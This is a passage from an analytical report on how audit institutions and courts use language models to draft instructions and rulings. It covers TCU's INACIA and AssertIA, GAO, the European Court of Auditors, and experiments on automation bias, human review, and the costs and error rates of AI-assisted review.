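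The rapporteur in TBI's case was free to disagree, since he overruled the auditors twice. A junior auditor may have less freedom, especially if accepting a draft takes one click but rejecting it requires a justification, or if managers count finished cases. None of the experiments described below tested this.

### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first figure or opinion on later judgment, and it can affect people who do check. Suppose a draft puts the overpricing in a contract at R$2 million. An auditor who recalculates it might stop at R$1.8 million, while a colleague who never saw the draft would have reached R$1.2 million. Telling the first auditor to check more carefully may not help, because the check starts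 from the draft.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that seeing an AI's predictions in pathology shifted people's assessments systematically towards them, and that time pressure made this anchoring worse. People who reported more professional experience relied less on the system. Judging tissue is quite different from judging a complaint, but the finding on time pressure is a concern for any court that has four minutes for each case.

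*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice came either before or after they made their own judgment. Wrong advice affected their judgments, particularly when it came first.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal justice, concludes that advice from AI tools has changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. But most of that research concerns risk scores, which a judge can weigh against everything else in the case. A finished draft from a language model is harder to set aside because it already contains the facts, the reasoning and the outcome.

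### Reviewing with and without AI

The most direct test of assisted review is a randomised trial by Worledge and colleagues. They worked with judges and staff of the Los Angeles court to build an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check debt cases against seven legal requirements. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not, explains why, and shows quotations or tables from the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. The table shows the accuracy of each group and of the assistant alone.

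| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
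| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement, including checking, by about a quarter. Students who used the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. They corrected most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working without it had avoided.

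These percentages are a poor measure of how well reviewers catch rare but serious defects, because most cases meet most requirements. Only 11 of the 204 reviews compared in each group involved a case that the court should have refused outright. The unaided students rejected 8 of them and the assisted students 9, so even with assistance two unjustified judgments would have gone through. In the last row of the table, the number of excessive requests that students caught rose from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18, but accuracy hardly changed because false alarms also rose. With so few defects, all of these differences are uncertain.

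The result probably applies best to questions that a short passage can settle. For example, a student can confirm in seconds that a payment date appears on page 2, but a quotation can't confirm a judgment such as whether TBI's right to be heard outweighed the good price on offer. The students were also new to the task and had more than twice as long as the court's staff, so the effect on experienced reviewers in a hurry could be larger or smaller.

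Two earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues summarise help explain the result. In one, 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the other, 59 law students wrote legal documents much faster with GPT-4, but the quality changed little.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a far larger experiment, randomly assigning 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive a chatbot with specific training, the chatbot with general training, or general training alone. The chatbot, JudgeGPT, used models of the GPT-4 family and searched Pakistani rulings and statutes. A district with the median share of trained users resolved about 6.3% more cases a year than it would have with no trained users, and appeals per resolved case did not rise.

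This is good evidence that the tool and training helped courts work faster, but it does not show whether judges caught the tool's errors. A losing party may not notice an invented precedent or may be unable to afford an appeal, and it will be years before researchers can count how many rulings higher courts reverse. In a blind comparison, GPT slightly favoured the trained judges' later opinions, but it compared the opinions only with each other, so it could not detect evidence that a judge had overlooked.

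The chat logs give some grounds for caution, because in about a fifth of the prompts users gave the chatbot a substantive part of the work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much input from the judge. The specific training moved use towards editing and summarising and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify.

### Why omissions get through

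A reviewer can use links to confirm that statements in the draft have sources, but has to read the file to find what is missing. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions even in principle, because finding them requires redoing the work. That is slightly too strong, since an experienced auditor may notice that a draft lacks something such cases usually contain. But if INACIA had left out TBI's complaint about two unread replies, an auditor could not have inferred it from experience, and every link in the draft could still have led to the right page.

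Hospitals have begun to measure whether human review catches AI errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. When the same six doctors wrote notes by hand, they left out the items the AI had omitted in 21 of 36 instances. The paper presents this as a sign that the items were not very important. It may also mean that a doctor checking the draft would not notice they were missing.

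Some omissions are easier to catch because the institution knows in advance what should be there. The Los Angeles assistant flags a missing sworn declaration because the law requires one. TCU could likewise use fixed lists for its admissibility criteria and usual proposals, but not for allegations, because a complainant can allege anything.

For less predictable material, software can narrow the search for errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that points reviewers of summarised witness testimony to omissions and unsupported claims. However, if the summary omits a fact and the tool misses the omission, the fact stays hidden from reviewers.

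### How many errors remain

Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts, 300 of which contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of those. They correct 240 and sign 60 drafts that are still wrong. The average catch rate hides which errors survive. In this invented breakdown, each faulty draft has one error:

| Error | Faulty drafts | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 200 | 190 (95%) | 10 |
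| Missing allegation or evidence | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 240 (80%) | 60 |

Omissions make up a third of the original errors but five sixths of the 60 that reach the judges. Better citation checks could remove at most ten of those 60, because the other 50 are omissions.

A rate as low as 80% is plausible. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. Misheard words are probably easier to spot than a missing allegation.

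A better model does not guarantee a better final result. If it halved the number of faulty drafts from 300 to 150, but reviewers became less careful and caught only 60% of them instead of 80%, 60 faulty drafts would still remain. An institution therefore has to measure the errors left after review as well as those in the drafts.

An institution also has to know how many errors its staff make without the system. Sixty serious errors in 1,000 instructions would be an improvement if TCU's auditors left 80 without it, but three times as many if they left 20. Pereira and colleagues did not measure this number, and the Los Angeles audit suggests that an institution should not assume it is small.

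### Does a 1% saving pay for the system?

By the estimate of Pereira and colleagues, a 1% cut in the auditor's time would cover INACIA's cost. That is 18 minutes out of 30 hours, worth $17.50 against a cost of $10, and those minutes have to be left over after review:

time saved = work the draft replaces − time spent checking and correcting it

An auditor who reads the whole file to look for omissions saves little more than the writing time. Suppose that reading and analysis take 22 of the 30 hours and writing takes 8. If checking and correcting the draft takes 7 hours and 42 minutes, the auditor saves 18 minutes. If it takes the full 8 hours, TCU has spent $10 without saving any time.

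The claim also leaves out the cost of errors that get through. At a saving of 1%, TCU gains $7.50 a case after paying for the system, or $7,500 over 1,000 cases, which is enough to redo about four cases by hand. If the 60 errors in the example all came on top of those auditors already make, and each forced TCU to start the case again, they would cost $105,000. To break even, the system would then need to save $115 a case, which is about two hours or 6.6% of the auditor's time, not counting the harm to the parties.

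Saving two hours in 30 may well be achievable. In Los Angeles, the assisted students were about a quarter faster even with checking included, but their files averaged 55 pages and their questions were fixed. Williams cites the "verification-value paradox", in which faster drafting increases the need to check by hand, often leaving little net benefit. To learn which pattern applies to its cases, TCU would have to time auditors from opening the file to signing the instruction.

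### Can review make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies assume, without testing, that people can do this, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. As a result, an agency can adopt a faulty system while relying on a safeguard that does not work. When an error gets through, the agency and the supplier can also blame the reviewer, who had formal control.

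An experiment gives some support to the idea that human review makes a system more acceptable to the public. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People generally consider judging by machine less fair than judging by humans, but letting a human consult the algorithm's recommendation and keep the final authority could close this gap. Seeing the process as fairer may be reasonable if the human improves the decision, but people could also be reassured by a human who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

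One reply to Green is that review without AI is often poor too. Of 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, the Los Angeles court rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. Rejecting the assistant because its users miss some errors would leave defendants with a process that misses more. The trial also weakens Green's general claim about human ability, because people corrected most of the AI's mistakes, at least on narrow questions with sources attached.

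Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process. The Los Angeles trial is the kind of evidence the first stage requires. The second stage is awkward for a court of accounts, which might have to seek approval from politicians whose spending it audits. Even so, Green is right that naming a responsible auditor does not show that the auditor will find the errors, and the published test of INACIA did not measure whether auditors would find them.

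### Ways to improve review

Source links and forming a view before seeing the draft have the best experimental support. For other designs, the evidence is indirect or missing.

Links work only if they lead to genuine text. The Los Angeles assistant extracts quotations, searches for them in the file and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes its explanation. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations led people to accept more wrong advice, while explanations that helped people verify the advice could reduce this. Their own trial tested links and recommendations together, so it does not show how much the links contributed.

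Experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that forming a view before seeing the AI's output protects against anchoring. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case before using AI to draft the ruling if he knows the area of law well (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). The drawback is that the judge has to do most of the work before using AI. A quicker option for an auditor would be to read the complaint, list its allegations and note a provisional outcome before opening the draft. Comparing the auditor's list with the allegations in the draft would also show whether one was missing. Auditors could make this comparison when using TCU's AssertIA, which involves them at each step.

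Requiring written reasons for accepting a draft, as well as for rejecting it, would remove one incentive to agree. But the stated reasons may not be the reviewer's real ones. Some of the human judges in the war crimes experiment gave reasons that weighed against their own decision, and a busy reviewer can now ask a model to write the reasons. A requirement to name the pages the auditor read and the strongest point against the proposal would be harder to satisfy without opening the file. None of the studies above tested whether this requirement helps.

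Planting errors in drafts gives reviewers a reason to look and lets the institution measure how many errors they catch. Someone changes a date or removes an allegation in a few drafts, counts how many of the changes reviewers notice, and restores the correct text before it can affect a case. The estimate is imprecise unless enough errors are planted. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Researchers have also tested language models this way. *Who Checks the Citations?* inserted citation errors into excerpts from legal briefs, producing a set of 1,300, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 of 55.0% implies a precision of about 41%, so most of its alarms were false.

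A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. One reader who catches 80% of 300 errors leaves 60. A second who independently catches 80% reduces that to 12, but if the second tends to miss the same errors, the number stays closer to 60. The Indian appeal tribunal that repeated six wholly or partly false precedents was, in effect, a second reader that started from the first one's text. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents. A false claim from an earlier screening could change the verdict of an agent judging other work, even when the agent could inspect the evidence. A second reader, human or machine, should therefore get the file before the first reader's conclusion.

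SARA, a tool for auditing companies' sustainability reports, logs every action the auditor takes. PwC Germany's auditors use it inside Microsoft Word to compare a report with up to 1,700 regulatory requirements. The program proposes passages that address each requirement and gives a provisional verdict on whether the report fulfils it (Hillebrand, de Oliveira and colleagues, *SARA*, 2026). The auditor confirms or rejects each passage and can add others, and the program recalculates the verdict after every change. When the company submits a revised report, SARA carries the earlier decisions over and flags those whose passages the company has changed or deleted.

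SARA leaves auditors many errors to correct. On two reports with 874 annotated requirements, it reached an average precision of 48.6% and a recall of 70.6% using GPT-5.4. Hillebrand and colleagues prioritized recall because an auditor can easily dismiss a wrong passage, while missing a relevant one is more serious. They did not test the verdicts, or whether auditors using SARA find the passages it misses.

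A log also needs interpretation. In a hospital pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 measured AI notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. The doctor at the low end may have had excellent drafts or may hardly have read them. Williams likewise notes that acceptance rates can reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. An institution can tell the difference only if someone independently rechecks a sample of accepted drafts against the file. Rechecking matters even more if the log is used to refine the system. Hillebrand and colleagues plan to use auditors' stored decisions to refine SARA's suggestions. If auditors have been confirming irrelevant passages too readily, the program will propose more of them.

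## How have audit institutions moved from prototype to pilot?

TCU first tested whether a language model could draft instructions on its own. It discarded that prototype and built AssertIA, which reads, searches and writes but leaves decisions to the auditor. Auditors received a pilot version in March 2025. GAO and the European Court of Auditors began with narrower tasks, such as sorting documents, and have kept their more ambitious tools in testing. Staff at all three institutions describe good early results but report no error rates.

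### A contract for research that might fail

TCU was increasingly short of staff, and complaints made up 40% of the cases it opened. Mitchell and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, explain that complaints were also simpler than most of TCU's other cases. Auditors already had electronic files and templates, so the next step was software that could read a complaint and write about its specific facts. Nobody sold such a product, so TCU asked research institutes and legal technology firms whether one was feasible. A few thought that large language models, which were about to come onto the market, might work, but they would not guarantee how well.

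TCU therefore chose a technology order (*encomenda tecnológica*), a type of contract that lets a Brazilian public body buy research without an ordinary tender when the research may not succeed. Under TCU's terms of reference, if the goal proved technically impossible through no fault of the supplier, the contract would end and TCU would pay for the work done.

The planners expected the research to take about four years and cost around R$5 million, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The terms of reference capped the project at three and a half years and R$6.2 million. TCU expected that cutting the time spent on instructions by 20% would save work worth R$10 million a year. On those figures, three years of use would be worth R$30 million, so a R$5 million project would break even with a one-in-six chance of success.

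The R$10 million estimate is probably too high for complaints alone. Pereira and colleagues estimate that processing 2,000 complaints by hand costs $3.5 million a year, or about R$17.5 million at five reais to the dollar. A 20% saving would be R$3.5 million. The two estimates nearly agree if TCU's planners assumed the same saving in all types of case, but the order covered only complaints. Even at R$3.5 million a year, a successful system would repay R$5 million in about 17 months if auditors spent the hours saved on other work TCU needed.

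### Choosing the riskier technology

TCU published an open call and received 18 proposals. TCU's *Parecer do Comitê Técnico de Especialistas da Encomenda Tecnológica* (2022) describes how a committee of experts, at first drawn from TCU's own staff, examined the proposals in three rounds over 45 working days. The committee rejected nine plainly unsuitable proposals in the first round. Some used models that could handle only short documents or needed about ten times more training data than TCU had.

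In the second round, three committee members chosen by lot read each remaining proposal and scored its research, solution and working method from 1 to 5. The committee picked three finalists by discussion, before anyone added up the scores, and these went on to interviews and product demonstrations. Of the finalists, NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria's bid had received 42 points out of 45, a consortium called CoreJur 41.5, and a firm called Finch 39.5, while a bid that missed the final had 39. Such small gaps mean little, since the three readers of one proposal scored its research 1, 3 and 5.

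It then recommended two bids that it considered equally competent but which used different technology. CoreJur, which included an AI centre at the Federal University of Goiás, wanted to train a separate model for each task. This was the established method and gave the best results at the time, but it required thousands of labelled documents, and a change in the law could mean retraining every model. NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria wanted to direct one large general model, such as GPT-3, with prompts. This required only hundreds of labelled documents, but the experts could not say whether the general model would match the specialised ones.

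TCU chose the general model in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. TCU's *Resultado da Seleção* gives the reasons. The bids differed by only 5% in cost and by two months in a two-and-a-half-year project, so price did not decide the choice. The selection panel thought TCU's staff could learn to write prompts more easily than they could maintain many models, and could later move the system to a newer model without retraining it. The second reason soon proved important because the prototype ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released when the panel made its choice.

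The experts had also warned that this method would send documents that were still confidential to a cloud service. During development, TCU could avoid the problem by giving the supplier only closed, public cases, from which the supplier had to remove personal details. TCU cannot do this in a pilot on live cases, because it treats every unfinished case as restricted. AssertIA runs in the cloud under a subscription reserved for TCU, and the subscription terms prohibit using the data to retrain models.

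### When TCU could stop

The terms of reference divided the project into three cycles: procurement complaints, complaints on other subjects, and procurement complaints under Brazil's 2021 procurement statute. In each cycle, the supplier would prepare the data and then deliver an analysis of the complaint, a dashboard for comparing it with earlier cases, and a draft instruction.

TCU planned several *stage gates*, points at which it would decide whether to go on:

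- After the data preparation in each cycle, TCU could end the contract on its own decision, after hearing the supplier and the experts.
- If a product missed the agreed minimum performance, the supplier had ten working days to correct it. A second failure ended the contract.
- If four short work periods in a row failed, TCU could also stop.

TCU could end the contract if a newer technology made the project pointless. This clause is sensible because the best method in the field changed between the selection and the first prototype.

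The payment plan gave the supplier a reason to exceed the minimum performance. A monthly fee would cover its costs with little profit, so its profit would come mainly from a bonus for reaching the minimum and a larger one for exceeding it. It would earn nothing extra for finishing early. Such a bonus encourages better work only if the score measures quality well. If TCU had paid according to a checklist score like the one Pereira and colleagues used for INACIA, the supplier could have earned more by adding routine proposals to every draft.

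The general model needed little labelled data, so TCU and the supplier agreed to use the first six months for building a proof of concept, the INACIA prototype, instead of preparing data. TCU judged the project feasible if an auditor was involved throughout, so it discarded the autonomous prototype and kept the contract.

TCU used this early gate to change the design. But "feasible" is not a numerical threshold, and Mitchell and colleagues mention no score below which TCU would have stopped. A team that has spent years planning a project can find reasons to continue in almost any result, so setting a threshold beforehand would have made the decision more convincing.

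### How AssertIA works

AssertIA consists of virtual rooms, each for one type of case or stage of TCU's procedure. In the room for complaints, one agent extracts the allegations, another writes about whether the claim is plausible, and another analyses the danger of delay. A room often has more than ten participants, including the auditor. The software passes each request to the agent best suited to answer it.

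Each agent has its own tools and its own prompts, which include examples. The agents that draft text can use TCU's document templates and style manual. In the room for paying debts in instalments, agents can call TCU's existing software that calculates what a person owes. Ordinary code suits this task because a model that calculated the interest itself could put a wrong figure in a document that leads to a demand for money.

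The auditor first selects which documents the agents may read. AssertIA then produces a briefing that covers the alleged irregularities, the defence, the relevant law and past rulings, and a timeline. Each item links to its source page in the case file. The auditor then chooses which part of the instruction to write and states a view on it. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an auditor writes that it is unreasonable to require bidders to own an asphalt plant, and asks the drafting agent to argue this from the purpose of the tender and the documents. The agent returns a reasoned passage with references.

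| | INACIA | AssertIA |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The complaint and its attachments | Those the auditor authorises |
| Order of steps | Fixed by the developers | Chosen by the auditor |
| Allegations | A list without page references | A list with links to pages |
| Likelihood of success | The model assigns a label | The auditor states a view and an agent argues for it |
| Result | A finished draft | Passages written one at a time |

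Based on watching auditors use the pilot, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the software should make auditors consciously write down a conclusion at each step. This fits the experiments by Agudo and colleagues on forming a view before seeing advice. It is still a hypothesis about AssertIA, since Mitchell and colleagues report no test of it.

The protection is also incomplete, because the auditor reads the briefing before stating a view. If the briefing leaves out an allegation, the auditor may assess all the others carefully and still miss that one. The authorisation step keeps confidential documents away from the agents, but if an auditor forgets to authorise an annex, the briefing will leave out any evidence in it. The labour court overlooked TBI's replies in much the same way.

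An agent that argues for whatever the auditor believes also creates a new risk that objections will go unmentioned. If TBI's auditors had typed into AssertIA that a notice was enough, a drafting agent would probably have given them a better-written argument for it, and the exchange would not have included the rapporteur's objection. TCU planned to address this by adding a feature in which two agents use past rulings to argue opposite sides of an allegation before the auditor decides. The feature would be most useful if it were on by default, because an auditor who feels certain is unlikely to ask for the other side.

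### Savings of 20% and 50%

Mitchell and colleagues report that AssertIA cut the time needed for most of the tasks tested by more than 20%. Several users also said they had more time to think about their decisions because routine work took less effort. In *Fiscalizações e decisões mais eficazes com análise de dados e inteligência artificial*, Lopes and Maia report that in user tests AssertIA cut the time needed to prepare an instruction by up to 50% in one kind of case, a special proceeding to recover lost public money. In these cases the auditor has to analyse replies from the people TCU has summoned, and TCU had customised AssertIA for such replies.

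"Up to 50%" is the best result, not the usual one. Neither article says how many auditors took part, how the time was measured, or whether that time included checking the output. Neither mentions a comparison group doing similar work without AssertIA. An auditor who finished faster may have had an easier case or already known the file. People who volunteer to test a new tool also tend to expect to like it.

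TCU's estimate of R$10 million assumed that the time for an entire instruction would fall by 20%. The pilot found a similar saving on the tested tasks, which would meet that target only if those tasks made up nearly all the work. For example, if the tested tasks take 12 of the 30 hours that an instruction requires, a 20% saving on them is 2.4 hours, or 8% of the total.

The articles also give no error rates for AssertIA's briefings or for the instructions that auditors signed. Without error rates, a 20% saving could mean that auditors work more efficiently or that they read less of the file. The report of more time to think suggests efficiency, but auditors who read less could also feel they have more time.

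Lopes and Maia describe another, larger saving that is harder to attribute to AssertIA. TCU wanted to know how a change in its case law would affect other cases, so it needed to find how past rulings treated "gross error" and "serious fault". Three auditors used AssertIA to look for the relevant wording in a random sample of documents and finished in about two weeks. Lopes and Maia say the job would otherwise have taken months. Part of the gain must have come from the sampling, because reading a sample by hand is much faster than reading everything. AssertIA's contribution would be the difference between two weeks and the time three auditors would have needed to read the same sample by hand.

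### The end of the contracted development

In their article, Luís Henrique Raja Gabaglia Mitchell and colleagues call AssertIA a pilot that had gone through two releases, with contracted development continuing until October 2026. Jornal Panorama Minas reports that TCU presented it in 2026 at a meeting of Brazil's courts of accounts, in a session on tools already in operation. Mitchell told the meeting that AI should change how auditors work and direct their attention to what matters most in the analysis.

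Under the terms of reference, TCU could add a final stage of 6 to 18 months in which the supplier supports the system and improves it based on real use. The supplier must also repair defects for a year after the contract ends. TCU considers the order fulfilled only once the system is in stable everyday use.

TCU scheduled a national forum on AI in public administration for 12 November 2026, led by Augusto Nardes, one of the two judges who disagreed in the road-design case. Jornal Plateia's *TCU reúne três poderes em Brasília para definir as regras e limites* (2026) announced that TCU would show new AI tools there for the first time, including some that trace irregularities in tenders and contracts. The announcement does not mention AssertIA, so it does not show whether TCU has moved AssertIA from pilot to regular use or paid for the additional stage.

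### GAO: a prototype for staff and rules for everyone

GAO publishes a list of its AI tools with the phase that each has reached. The table summarises the list as of March 2026.

| Phase | Tools |
|---|---|
| Operational | Searching audits of organisations that spend federal money; grouping public comments by topic; turning documents into tables; finding laws that order GAO to carry out an audit; summarising a staff survey |
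| Late-stage prototype | A generative AI tool for GAO staff |
| Early-stage prototype | Matching GAO's reports to the interests of members of Congress; tracking the benefits of its recommendations |
| Concept exploration | Finding common ideas in survey answers and expert discussions; answering IT and policy questions from staff |

Three of the five operational tools use a large language model. All five find, sort or condense material, so a mistake usually wastes an auditor's time or causes them to miss a document. None drafts findings or recommendations. The staff tool could come closer to drafting them, since GAO intends it to support many kinds of audit work and give access to the data behind audit findings.

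The staff tool is probably Galileo, a language model system that GAO released internally in 2023. If so, it was still a prototype more than two years later. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes GAO's chief information officer, Beth Killoran, as saying that GAO built its own system because it has to follow accounting and audit standards. GAO staff loaded the agency's audit reports into Galileo and checked whether it gave the same answers as people would. Killoran reported "pretty high success" but gave no figure. Like the test of INACIA, this check measures agreement with staff, so a mistake made by both Galileo and the staff would count as a success.

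GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, sets three conditions for AI-generated content that informs an audit. A person must review it before use, it must rest on source material that others can verify, and GAO must disclose it. Any system that informs a published finding will also need a record of its data sources, processing steps and outside suppliers. GAO says the reason is its reputation, because Congress relies on its reports being accurate and nonpartisan.

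GAO will pilot every broad use of AI before making a large or long-term investment. An internal council will evaluate the pilot and advise a governance board, which can approve, suspend or end the use. This resembles TCU's stage gates. GAO also wants to set the criteria for judging a pilot when the board approves it, so that staff collect the necessary data from the start. TCU's published account of its proof of concept includes no such criteria.

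GAO has yet to carry out much of its strategy. On a scale of foundational, developing and advanced, it rates itself developing in four of five areas and foundational in data and infrastructure, the area that includes the rules on review and sources. It has not yet created processes for tracking the costs and benefits of each tool, and it plans to develop measures of results before the 2027 edition. Until then, the board can discontinue a tool that misses its performance threshold, but GAO still has to set many of those thresholds.

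### The European Court of Auditors: an agent for procurement audits

The European Court of Auditors uses AI mostly to prepare evidence. In a 2026 article in its journal, Emanuele Fossati, who heads AI strategy and adoption in its data team, describes how auditors use AI to sort thousands of EU-funded projects into categories. The project descriptions are in many languages, so sorting them by hand would be impractical. Auditors write the criteria, the data team helps turn them into prompts, and the results help the auditors choose which projects to examine. The court also uses AI to compare versions of a law, group open answers in surveys and summarise meetings.

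In one project, auditors used AI to check whether new European Commission proposals reflected the recommendations in the auditors' published reports. Reading all the drafts would have taken weeks, but the AI comparison covered every recommendation in less than 48 hours. The auditors then verified the results, which apparently took additional time. They could easily find a false match by opening the proposal, but to find a missed match they would have to read the drafts.

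The most ambitious tool is an agent that helps auditors complete an *audit programme*, the list of questions an audit has to answer. It is initially for public procurement audits. Auditors assemble the relevant laws, manuals and evidence, then rewrite their questions as prompts. Fossati explains that they must also spell out professional knowledge that seems obvious to them, or the agent may produce irrelevant observations. They review the agent's answers and revise the prompts until the answers meet their expectations.

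Fossati calls the early results impressive in their consistency and correctness but gives no figures. That verdict calls for some caution because of how the prompts are revised. If auditors adjust them until the answers on a set of procurement files are right, they should expect good answers on those files. Van der Sluis's scores for the Dutch government reports also rose after he reworded his prompts. Results on files not used to adjust the prompts would be better evidence. The European Court of Auditors plans to strengthen its checks before more auditors use the agent.

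Auditors keep their prompts and the model's output as audit evidence. A reviewer can then see what an auditor asked and spot a question that was leading or left out part of the issue. TCU asks auditors using AssertIA to write down their views, which serves a related purpose. Neither record proves that the auditor checked the model's answer, but a reviewer can use either one to ask the auditor about it.

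Fossati also admits that the effect of AI on audit work is hard to measure. Audits differ too much for simple productivity figures, staff use the tools in different ways, and fast adoption leaves few non-users to compare them with. He would look instead for visible changes in audit practice and for better evidence and reports.

The last of these difficulties is a reason to measure early, while some teams still work without the tool. Differences in how people use it are less of an obstacle. The Pakistani judges in Mehmood and colleagues' experiment also used their chatbot in different ways, but the researchers could still estimate its average effect because they had assigned it at random. The variety of audits is a more serious problem, because an audit office has no unit as simple to count as a court's resolved cases. But the European Court of Auditors could measure narrower things, such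 as how many of the agent's answers auditors reject, or how often two auditors assign a project to a different category than the model did.

### Brazil's other courts of accounts

Brazil has 33 courts of accounts: TCU, 27 for the states and the Federal District, and five for municipalities. Rodrigues, Machado and colleagues, in *Inteligência Artificial em Tribunais de Contas*, sent all of them a questionnaire and received 24 usable answers, with data from 2024. Twenty said they used some form of AI. The national share would be 61% if none of the other nine courts used AI, and 88% if all of them did.

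These figures cover more than large language models. Two of the 20 courts reported only robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying data between forms. The other 18 used natural language processing, which includes language models and older programs for searching and sorting text. The survey therefore shows that AI is common in Brazilian courts of accounts, but not how many have a model that drafts text for a case.

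Nineteen courts were developing AI themselves, 14 were buying it, and 11 were doing both. Only the courts of Minas Gerais, Amazonas and the state of Rio de Janeiro had ethical standards for using AI in audits. Fifteen others, including TCU, used AI without such standards. Some may have adopted standards since 2024, and a court can have good security or review rules without calling them ethical standards.

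Newer tools come closer to the judges' own work. According to Jornal Panorama Minas, Aurora, a system at the court of accounts in Pernambuco, organises case information, flags matters that need attention and suggests a structure for the rapporteur's vote. The Federal District's Ement.AI reads reports and votes, identifies the legal points and writes headnotes, which the judges' offices then check. That check matters because a program that summarised a rapporteur's first vote could produce a headnote as misleading as the one in TCU's road-design case.

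Minas Gerais uses a different design to monitor spending that members of parliament add to the budget. The software turns a user's question into a database query, runs the query and puts the result into words. The amounts come from the database, which reduces the risk of invented figures. The model can still misread the question, for example by giving the amount promised when the user wanted the amount paid, so the user should be able to see the query.

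In September 2026 the court of accounts in Paraíba launched Seixas, an assistant that searches, summarises and explains case documents and connects data from different parts of a file. It includes a bank of ready-made prompts (Leite, 2026, *Tribunal de Contas lança IA Seixas com banco de prompts*). Shared prompts make the treatment of similar cases more consistent, but a poor prompt would affect every case in which it was used.

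### Do the virtues of auditors slow them down?

*Scaling artificial intelligence (AI) in Public Audit Institutions* (Mdhlalose, 2026) reviews 60 publications and argues that independence, conservatism, transparency and accountability to parliament make audit institutions trustworthy but are also the greatest obstacle to using AI widely. It concludes that audit institutions need their own approach to adoption and should not simply adapt one from private companies.

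GAO fits this description well. It ties its rules on AI to its reputation, and its staff tool was still a prototype in March 2026, when many companies already used similar products. Independence also brings practical constraints. An audit office that must protect confidential evidence cannot give its files to just any supplier, and one that criticises other agencies for poor controls will look foolish if its own are poor. GAO says it will hold itself to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits.

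The Brazilian evidence gives the argument less support. TCU has the same duties of independence and transparency, yet it chose the less proven technology before ChatGPT existed. Most courts of accounts in the survey adopted AI before they had ethical standards for it, whereas excessive caution would have led them to set the standards first. Fossati also describes adoption in public audit as fast and broad.

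Weak performance is also a simpler explanation for some of the delay. TCU gave up on a system that worked alone after a prototype showed that it needed an auditor. A private firm with no duty to parliament would have had good reason to do the same. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare audit institutions with organisations that do similar work under looser obligations, such as private audit firms. Comparing audit institutions with one another is less informative because they share most of the traits in question.

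Audit institutions have moved quickly to use language models for search, sorting and summaries, but slowly to use them for drafting findings or proposed rulings. Their duties slow this drafting in particular, because someone has to be able to defend each sentence to a parliament or a party to a case. Part of this delay is useful because it gives the institutions time to find out how often the tools are wrong.

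Transparency can also speed up adoption. TCU published its terms of reference, the experts' assessments and its reasons for choosing the supplier, so another court of accounts can copy the contract without repeating three years of planning. The terms of reference protect TCU's right to share the finished software with state and municipal courts for free. Those courts would learn more from the software if TCU published the pilot's error rates, including the allegations that AssertIA missed.

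## What have courts tried in live cases?

Courts now use language models in live cases to translate evidence, summarise files, write headnotes and draft decisions. Some have published how often their staff use these tools or how many more cases they finish, but hardly any have published how often the output is wrong. The best evidence on quality comes from a master's dissertation about the headnotes a model writes for Brazil's Supreme Federal Court.

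### Translations, summaries and transcripts

Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals started with AI translation. Documents filed in Singapore's courts must be in English (Lum, 2025, *Small Claims Tribunals Roll Out AI-Powered Translation Service*). Since December 2024, parties have been able to scan a code to get the claim form and the notice of consultation in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. According to the Singapore Judiciary, the courts extended the service in March 2025 to evidence such as witness statements and emails.

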